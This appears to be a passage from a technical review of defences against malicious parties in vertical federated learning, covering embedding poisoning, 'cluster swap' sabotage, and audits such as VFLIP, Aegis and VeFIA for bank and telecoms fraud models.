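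L contains embeddings that lie on a simple surface, and S contains the corruption, which should affect only a few records. The server learns the surface with an autoencoder that tolerates a few large outliers, then repairs each record much as CoPur does. Finally, it trains the real top model on the repaired embeddings.

The assumption that few records are corrupted is essential. For a linear version of the autoencoder, the guarantee requires that the poisoned share β satisfies

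β/(1 − β) ≤ 9/(121 · μ · r)

Here r is the number of dimensions of the surface, and μ, which is at least 1, grows if a few records alone define some of those dimensions. Even if r and μ are both 1, the limit on β is only about 7%, and it falls to about 0.7% if r is 10. A cluster swap can affect far more records than that. If it swaps every record one-to-one, the server can fit the false combinations with a surface as simple as the true one, leaving S empty.

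The tests used a backdoor attack that changed the predicted class of NUS-WIDE images to "buildings". With four parties, RVFR reduced the attack's success rate from 49.3% to 3.6%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 86.4% to 83.5%. With two parties, the success rate fell from 99.3% to 9.5%, and accuracy barely changed.

The two-party result is surprising because the recovery theorem requires an honest majority. Perhaps the server doesn't have to identify the corrupted party if false combinations are rare. Even a poor compromise between the two parties' embeddings could disrupt a backdoor, as long as the surface comes mostly from honest records. A complete cluster swap removes that advantage.

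### Replacing what a suspect sends

The defence in *VFLIP* checks for a change between training and use, so it doesn't rely on poisoned records being rare. After the vote, the server removes the flagged embedding, reconstructs the full set of embeddings from the remaining ones with the masked autoencoder, and passes the reconstruction to the top model.

In the example with the bank, the retailer and the telecoms company, the autoencoder learns from the swapped records. When a group A record later arrives as (1, 1, 1), the bank's and retailer's embeddings both predict −1 for the telecoms company. The telecoms company therefore gets two votes against it, which is more than half of three. Each honest party gets only one vote against it, from the telecoms company's embedding. The server reconstructs the telecoms company's value as −1, which the top model associates with group A, and predicts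 the correct group.

VFLIP is a promising defence against a cluster swap in a project with several overlapping honest parties, although its published tests cover only backdoors. It remained effective when the researchers raised the poisoning budget (presumably the share of target-class records the attacker altered) from 10% to 90%. With eight parties, three of them malicious, the backdoors succeeded at least 98.5% of the time without a defence. VFLIP reduced the average success rate to between 3% and 17%, depending on the dataset, but also lowered accuracy by about 3 to 5.5 points.

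*SecureSplit* (2026) reports that in later tests VFLIP only partly stopped backdoors, and that median-type rules from HFL also gave limited protection. It proposes transforming the embeddings and then filtering them by majority. *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026) proposes comparing each embedding with a prototype, or typical example, of its class, on the assumption that poisoning makes embeddings within a class less similar. But if a party replaces all its embeddings of 3s with embeddings of 7s, the replacements still resemble one another, and the server would probably build its prototype for 3s from 7s.

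### Using labels to find the weaker party

A server with labels can distinguish two parties that would otherwise be tied. Yang, Fan and colleagues use this in RDC-GVFL, a defence for graph data presented in *A Robust Detection and Correction Framework for GNN-based Vertical Federated Learning*. The bottom models are graph neural networks, which combine each record's features with those of linked records.

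After training, the server asks the parties for their embeddings of labelled validation records. It measures each party's contribution by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory that averages how much a member adds over every order in which a group could form. With two parties, the first party's value is

φ_1 = ½ · [F({1}) − F(∅)] + ½ · [F({1, 2}) − F({2})]

where F is 1 if the top model classifies the record correctly using the listed parties' embeddings, and 0 otherwise. Suppose party 1 alone gives the right answer, party 2 alone gives the wrong one, and both together also give the wrong one. If F(∅) is 0, party 1 scores 0.5 and party 2 scores −0.5. The server adds up the scores and treats the lowest-scoring party as malicious.

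From then on, the server ignores what that party sends. For each new record, it finds the training record whose embeddings from the other parties best match the new record's, and uses the suspect's stored embedding for that training record instead.

The researchers assumed clean training and tested systems of two to four parties, with one attacker that acted only after training. The table shows accuracy with two parties on Cora, a network of 2,708 research papers linked by citations.

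| Attack | No defence | RDC-GVFL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.10% | 70.93% |
| Altered graph links | 67.80% | 70.76% |
| Added noise | 69.93% | 70.76% |
| Missing embeddings | 52.97% | 70.76% |
| Feature flipping | 20.50% | 70.76% |

The server discards whatever the attacker sends, so the defended accuracy is the same for all four attacks. The server identified the malicious party in every two-party test. But it always flags one party as malicious, even if everyone is honest, which lowered accuracy by 9 points in the test without an attack. When the attacker added noise, the defense improved accuracy by less than 1 point.

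Timing would determine how well this works against a cluster swap. In the earlier four-class example, the bank's view is right 70% of the time and the telecoms company's 90%. Suppose the telecoms company swapped every record during training, and the top model could still reach 70% with only the bank's embeddings. If the telecoms company sends true embeddings for the validation records, the model scores about 3%, whether it uses that company's embeddings alone or both parties' embeddings. The average Shapley values are then 0.35 for the bank and −0.32 for the telecoms company, so the server correctly identifies the telecoms company as the corrupted party.

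The stored embeddings are false, but the top model has learned to interpret them. In this example, they would raise accuracy from 3% to about 48%, still below the bank's 70%, because each replacement comes from another record that may belong to a different class.

If the telecoms company keeps swapping until validation is over, the model scores 90% with the company's embeddings. The company's Shapley value is 0.55 and the bank's is again 0.35, so a neutral server would wrongly identify the bank as malicious and replace its embeddings. The server can use labels to tell which of two parties is malicious, but only if the malicious party has already changed its behaviour when the server checks.

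### Proofs and weights

Cryptography can force a party to follow certain rules without revealing its data. In *RoPA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use proofs that let the server verify the integrity of embeddings without seeing them. They also use commitments, which fix a value without revealing it, to catch free-riders. They report that accuracy improved by 3% to 15% under embedding poisoning and free-riding, and that the overhead of checking the proofs was about an eighth of that of the original technique.

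A proof can verify a property of an embedding, such as whether every number lies within an allowed range, but a real embedding from the wrong customer would also pass that check. A commitment could in principle stop the telecoms company from changing a customer's data between training and use, but it couldn't show that the company had filed the right data under that customer's number. Commitments made during training also wouldn't cover new records, which are most of what a model receives in use.

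Some of the same researchers combine a filter with adaptive weights in *Secure weighted aggregation for VFL with malicious passive parties* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The server calculates a maximum tolerated distance and removes embeddings beyond it. It then adapts the weights so that the defence also works on long-tailed data, in which a few classes account for most records. Fraud data is an extreme case, and a crude distance filter could easily discard the rare class. The scheme also hides individual embeddings with masks and encryption. In simulations with data poisoning, accuracy was about 5% to 10% higher than with other recent methods.

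Like other outlier checks, a distance limit would miss a complete swap, even if the server applied it within each class.

Scaling down a party's embedding may not limit its influence. If the server multiplies the embedding by 0.1, a trainable top model can learn weights ten times as large and make the same predictions. Varying the scaling factor from record to record could avoid this, but the server would have to identify which records to distrust.

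### Making the parties' messages comparable

In *Byzantine-robust distributed vertical learning over time-varying networks*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) reformulate the training problem so that the parties exchange comparable numbers, which makes a robust method like those in HFL possible. The parties communicate over a network whose connections change.

A linear model illustrates the idea. Let X_k contain party k's features, with one row per record, and let θ_k be its weights. The parties' contributions add up to the scores z = Σ_k X_k θ_k, and training minimises

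f(z) + Σ_k r_k(θ_k)

where f measures the error and r_k penalises large weights. The parties can't solve this separately because the error depends on all their contributions. Fenchel duality, a method for convex problems, turns it into

minimise f*(α) + Σ_k r_k*(−X_kᵀ α)

The functions f* and r_k* are derived from f and r_k, and α contains one number per record. Each party has its own term, but all parties should agree on the same α. If each party keeps a copy of α, the third number in every copy refers to the same record, so the parties can compare their copies directly.

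The researchers add an ℓ1 penalty, which is based on absolute differences. Such a penalty on the differences between two parties' copies gives an extreme value no more influence than a moderately wrong one, just as 900 had no more effect than 9 in the three-party example. They prove upper limits on the remaining error and test the algorithm in numerical simulations.

Even so, a saboteur could follow the algorithm exactly but put the rows of X_k in the wrong order. Its copy of α would be a plausible response to false data, and the other parties couldn't tell whether it differed because of sabotage or because the party had information they lacked. The penalty would limit the saboteur's influence, but it would also limit the influence of an honest party with valuable information. The dual approach also requires a convex problem, whereas Tasneem's attack targets systems with a neural network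 on the server.

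## Can a party's honesty be tested before and after deployment?

The simplest test measures the finished model's accuracy on labelled records kept out of training. A saboteur can pass it by continuing to swap embeddings until the test ends. In the four-class example, the model then scores 90%, instead of the 3% it would score on true embeddings. The test therefore works only if the telecoms company can't tell test requests from live ones. Nobody appears to have studied this for a cluster swap, so this conclusion rests on reasoning alone.

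### Telling a test from live use

A party may be able to tell when it is being tested. During training, the server returns a gradient for each embedding, but it has no reason to do so in a test. Once the model is in use, the active party pays for each record it queries under the usual business model, according to *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A partner that no longer receives gradients and doesn't yet receive payments can therefore guess that a test is under way.

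A party can also recognize a test by the age of the records. To test a fraud model, the bank needs transfers whose outcome it already knows, so it has to ask about customers as they were months ago, while live requests concern today's transfers.

The bank could instead hide when it starts to rely on the model. It could run the model on live transfers for several months, pay as usual, ignore the predictions, and compare them with the outcomes once customers have had time to complain. If the company switches to true embeddings during this period, the bank sees the errors before they cause any losses. The model still works if the company keeps swapping. Continuing the comparison after release would limit the damage from a later switch to the period before outcomes arrive.

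If old records look the same as new ones, as with images, the bank could mix labelled records in with its live requests. Ten labelled records would be enough in the four-class example. A model with 90% accuracy gets five or fewer of ten right only about once in 600 tests, and a model with 3% accuracy almost never gets more than five right. Fraud detection would need more care, because a random sample of 100 customers includes only about one victim.

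Sending true embeddings for only one live request in ten would make the company's attack harder to notice, but also much less harmful. Accuracy in the example would then be about 81%, and the bank would need a few hundred labelled records to distinguish that reliably from 90%.

### Asking for the same record twice

The bottom model stops changing once training ends, so an honest party that receives the same request twice should send the same vector twice, unless it adds random noise for privacy. If the saboteur in Tasneem's attack draws a new substitute each time, two requests for customer 20718 produce two different vectors. The bank could also run this check during training by repeating a request before the next update. A careful saboteur would avoid detection by always using the same substitute for each customer.

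The bank could also detect the switch to true embeddings by repeating requests. It would store the vectors from the last pass through the training data and ask for some of them again after release. An honest party's vectors should have changed very little, while those of a company that had stopped swapping would now come from a different group.

However, the company needs the identifiers to look up its data, so it can keep a list of the training customers and continue to swap only their data. The model would then stay accurate on training records and fail on new ones. The bank might mistake this for overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data and does badly on other data.

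### Aegis replays the whole job

Other checks examine how a party produced its messages. *Aegis* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that logs every message between the parties and can later repeat the training job. The system runs in the network gateway that all the messages pass through, and it relies on the parties being unable to tamper with that gateway.

During training, Aegis checks the order of the messages against a finite state machine, which lists the permitted steps and what may follow each one. An early "stop" command or an extra message containing labels would raise an alarm. A key service issues and keeps the encryption keys, so Aegis can also decrypt the messages and check properties such as size and data type. Checking message order took about one second for a 129-second training job. A cluster swap would pass all these checks, because the saboteur still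 sends the kind of vector expected at that step.

After training, Aegis can repeat the job with the stored training data, code, settings and random seeds, and compare the results with the logged messages. Zhang and colleagues report that verification takes up to 84% of the original job's time. They measured this on tree-based models and logistic regression with at most 30,000 records, so the figure could be quite different for neural networks.

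A replay of a company's calculations would expose it if it had computed the correct embeddings and then swapped them between customers before sending them. But the replay would miss a company that had filed customer B's features under customer A's number before training, because it would use the same false features and produce the same messages. Zhang and colleagues call Aegis only "partially secure" against poisoning for this reason.

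They also write that Aegis detects 95% of threat models. That figure is a share of the attack types they list, not a measured detection rate. Their list has ten entries, so 95% would fit if they counted nine as fully detected and model poisoning as half detected.

### VeFIT and an audit in sealed hardware

Huang and colleagues study a party that trains honestly and starts cheating only after the model is deployed. In their attack, VeFIT, the party infers the labels of some training records and uses them to train a stand-in for the top model. It then learns one fixed change to its features and another to its bottom model's weights. It chooses these changes to cause wrong predictions while keeping the embeddings close to the honest ones. It can apply them to any record without recomputing them.

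When the party tampered with every request, accuracy fell by an average of 34.49 percentage points across four datasets. The researchers also tested three existing defences, including VFedAD and VFLIP, with half the requests tampered. On average, the defences caught 29% of the tampered requests, and only about 53% of the requests they flagged had been tampered with, compared with the 50% expected from random flagging.

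Huang and colleagues argue that attacks during training are easier to detect, because the attacker has to manipulate embeddings for a long time, which changes the embeddings' statistics. Tasneem's results suggest otherwise, since the autoencoder caught at most 1.5% of the swaps.

The proposed audit, VeFIA, uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The researchers used Intel's version, SGX. The telecoms company answers live requests on its ordinary graphics card. The bank secretly sends a random sample of the same identifiers to the sealed area of the company's machine, which runs those records through the first layers of the bottom model. An independent coordinator calculates the remaining layers because sealed areas are slow. If the two results for a record differ, the company has tampered with it.

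The company might try to load false data or a different model into the sealed area. To prevent this, VeFIA stores hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the data change. It hashes the dataset before training and the model after the bank has tested it.

If the company tampers with m of N requests and the bank checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

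where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The table shows how much tampering it takes to make detection 99.99% certain.

| | Bank marketing | Card fraud | Medical images | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 74.97% | 97.97% | 97.26% | 66.99% |
| Accuracy under VeFIT | 54.22% | 48.64% | 61.70% | 34.67% |
| Requests | 21,969 | 170,589 | 17,687 | 15,000 |
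| Share checked | 34.4% | 39.6% | 0.42% | 0.35% |
| Tampering needed, by formula | 0.11% | 0.011% | 11.69% | 16.15% |
| Tampering needed, in tests | 0.10% | 0.010% | 10.40% | 11.21% |

Huang and colleagues summarise the last row as an average of 5.4%, but its values differ by a factor of a thousand. The image models take much longer to run in sealed hardware, so the bank can check only about 52 of the 15,000 CIFAR-10 requests. If the company tampered with 1% of those 15,000, the audit would miss it more often than not.

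The tests also look slightly too favourable. With 11.21% tampering on CIFAR-10, the formula gives a detection probability of about 99.8%. The tests may have included too few trials to distinguish that from 99.99%. The formula's own thresholds average 7.0%.

The audit found every tampered request in its samples and raised no false alarms. It added almost no delay, because the bank checks only as many requests as the sealed hardware can process in the time the live predictions take. A change to training that hides the company's data from the coordinator lowered accuracy by 0.51 points on average. The bank also needs a partner with suitable processors and a coordinator that won't collude with that partner.

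### Would the audit stop a cluster swap?

Random checks on live requests wouldn't reveal a cluster swap, because the saboteur is sending correct embeddings by then. The test before release might reveal it, although nobody has tried it. The bank secretly sends the identifiers of its validation records to the sealed area, which loads the data that VeFIA hashed before training. The company can't keep swapping during this test, so the model in the four-class example would score about 3%.

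The company could submit a bottom model that imitates the swap. This model would pass the test, but its hash would commit the company to using it afterwards. The swap would then continue in live use but do no harm, because the top model has learned to reverse it.

The company could also rearrange its data before VeFIA calculates the hash. Huang and colleagues point out that the company doesn't yet know which records the bank will use for training. If the company swaps the groups in every record, the model receives the same swapped data in training and in use, and works normally. If it swaps them in a random half of the records, accuracy in the four-class example falls from 90% to about 75%, but the bank sees the drop in the test.

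This protection works only if the data exists before training starts. Huang and colleagues give the example of real-time card fraud detection, where the most useful information may be only hours old. A dataset hashed last year can't contain this morning's SIM change. The company could rearrange its old data and report new events truthfully, and VeFIA would have no earlier hash to compare with the new data.

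### A correct computation on false data

Cryptographic proofs have the same limitation. As *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) explains, the party doing the calculation commits to its data and then proves that it calculated the result correctly, without revealing the data. For an embedding h, it could prove that it knows features x and parameters θ such that

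commit(x) = c_x, commit(θ) = c_θ and h = f_θ(x)

where c_x and c_θ are the published commitments. This rules out exchanging embeddings after the calculation, but not supplying another customer's data as x from the start. To rule that out, the bank needs evidence that x is true.

Alaa, González Ferreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs*, add short, quickly checkable proofs to split learning, in which a client and a server each run part of one neural network. They want each participant to prove that it ran its part honestly on the raw data. However, the equation they describe proving is

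W′ = W + K · U

where W and W′ are the old and new weights, U is a private update and K is the weight given to it. It proves that someone added the update correctly. The raw data doesn't appear in it.

Alaa and colleagues also suggest using some validated samples that attackers don't know about. In the fraud project, some bank employees could have phone contracts with the telecoms company and tell the bank when they change SIM cards. These cases alone wouldn't reveal a consistent swap, because employees with new cards and those with old cards would have different kinds of vectors whether or not the company had swapped them. The bank wouldn't know which kind should represent a new card.

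Checks against employees' own reports would be more useful combined with commitments. The company would first commit to its data on every customer. The bank would then ask it to reveal the employees' entries, with the employees' consent, and compare them with what the employees had reported. If 10% of all entries were false, checking 30 employees would give the bank about a 96% chance of finding at least one false entry. The company would still have to prove that its embeddings came from the committed data. This combination is an inference from the two ideas, and nobody appears to have built it for VFL.

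### Privacy measures hide the evidence

Protecting a party's data conflicts with checking its work, a problem Huang and colleagues call the "privacy-auditing contradiction". To deal with it, Aegis gives one trusted body access to the keys, and VeFIA relies on a chip and an outside coordinator. Many other systems simply hide the embeddings.

In *EASTER*, for example, each passive party uses the other parties' public keys to generate the random numbers that mask its embedding. *Efficient Vertical Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2023) describes a system in which the parties also mask what they send during testing. The system assumes honest-but-curious parties and could be vulnerable to malicious ones. The paper proposes verifying each sender's identity as a remedy, but that would not tell a bank whether the data from a partner it already knows is true.

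Suppose the bank, the telecoms company and a retailer each contribute one number, and secure aggregation lets the bank see only the total. The bank asks for the same record twice, and the total changes from 4 to 6. It knows its own number hasn't changed, but it can't tell which partner's number has. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) shows that a malicious server can get around secure aggregation, so the parties may hide evidence of sabotage without reliably protecting their data.

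Measuring accuracy on held-out records still works if the parties hide their embeddings, because the bank needs only the predictions and the labels.

### Working without the partner

Zhao and colleagues consider limiting a backdoor's effects more useful than only detecting it, because a bank can't simply drop a suspect partner.

*From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) distinguishes between training models that need all parties for a prediction and models that each party can use alone. A cautious bank could train both kinds. It could then compare their accuracy to see whether the partner's data helps, and fall back on the model trained on only its own features if it had to end the partnership.

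The bank's own model could also give an early warning without labels. In the four-class example, its predictions match the joint model's on 64% of records while the company swaps its embeddings, but on 12% once the company starts sending true ones.

Gao, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Complementary Knowledge Distillation for Robust and Privacy-Preserving Model Serving*, build the fallback into the joint model. The active party first trains a model on its own features. The passive parties then learn to correct its errors, and the final score is

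F = f_0 + α · (Σ_k λ_k h_k) / (Σ_k λ_k)

where f_0 is the active party's own score, h_k is passive party k's correction, λ_k is the weight of that correction, and α, which they set to 1.5, scales the average. The sums include only the parties that reply in time. If none do, the active party uses f_0 alone. During training, it also adjusts its own model to imitate the joint predictions, which is the "distillation" in the title.

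The table shows the AUC, which is the chance that the model scores a random positive record above a random negative one. The tasks are predicting ad clicks (Criteo and Avazu), film ratings (HetRec) and deaths in hospital (MIMIC-III).

| AUC | Criteo | Avazu | HetRec | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active party's model, trained alone | 72.2% | 69.8% | 68.6% | 63.9% |
| New method, no partners at prediction | 72.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 64.1% |
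| New method, some partners at prediction | 74.5% | 74.3% | 73.4% | 69.3% |

On Criteo, the AUC was 76.6% with all four partners. Removing one partner lowered it only slightly, to 76.2%, while removing all four lowered it by about 4 points. In a two-party project, removing the only partner leaves just the active party's own model.

Gao and colleagues explicitly exclude Byzantine attackers, so these figures measure what happens when honest partners are missing. Distillation could pass some of a saboteur's damage to the fallback model if the joint predictions were poor during training. A bank could avoid this by training its fallback model separately, but the model would score 0.2 to 0.4 points lower on these datasets.

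Adding up separate scores also limits what the model can learn. It couldn't learn the earlier rule that a payment is suspicious when it comes from a different country than the customer's phone, because neither country is suspicious by itself.

*Vertical Federated Learning with Missing Features During Training and Inference* (Valdeira, Wang and Chi, 2024) presents LASER-VFL, a method that keeps a trainable network to combine the parties' data. It averages the embeddings of whichever parties are available and trains on random subsets of them, so the same networks can make predictions for any subset. On CIFAR-100, with the images divided among four parties and each part missing half the time, the paper reports a 19.3% improvement in accuracy. It reports a 9.5% improvement even with nothing missing, and suggests that training on subsets helps prevent overfitting.

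Valdeira and colleagues designed the method for missing data, not sabotage. Some training subsets would include a saboteur's embeddings, which could affect the shared network even after the saboteur left. But the bank could measure the accuracy of its solo predictions on its own labelled records without the partner's help.
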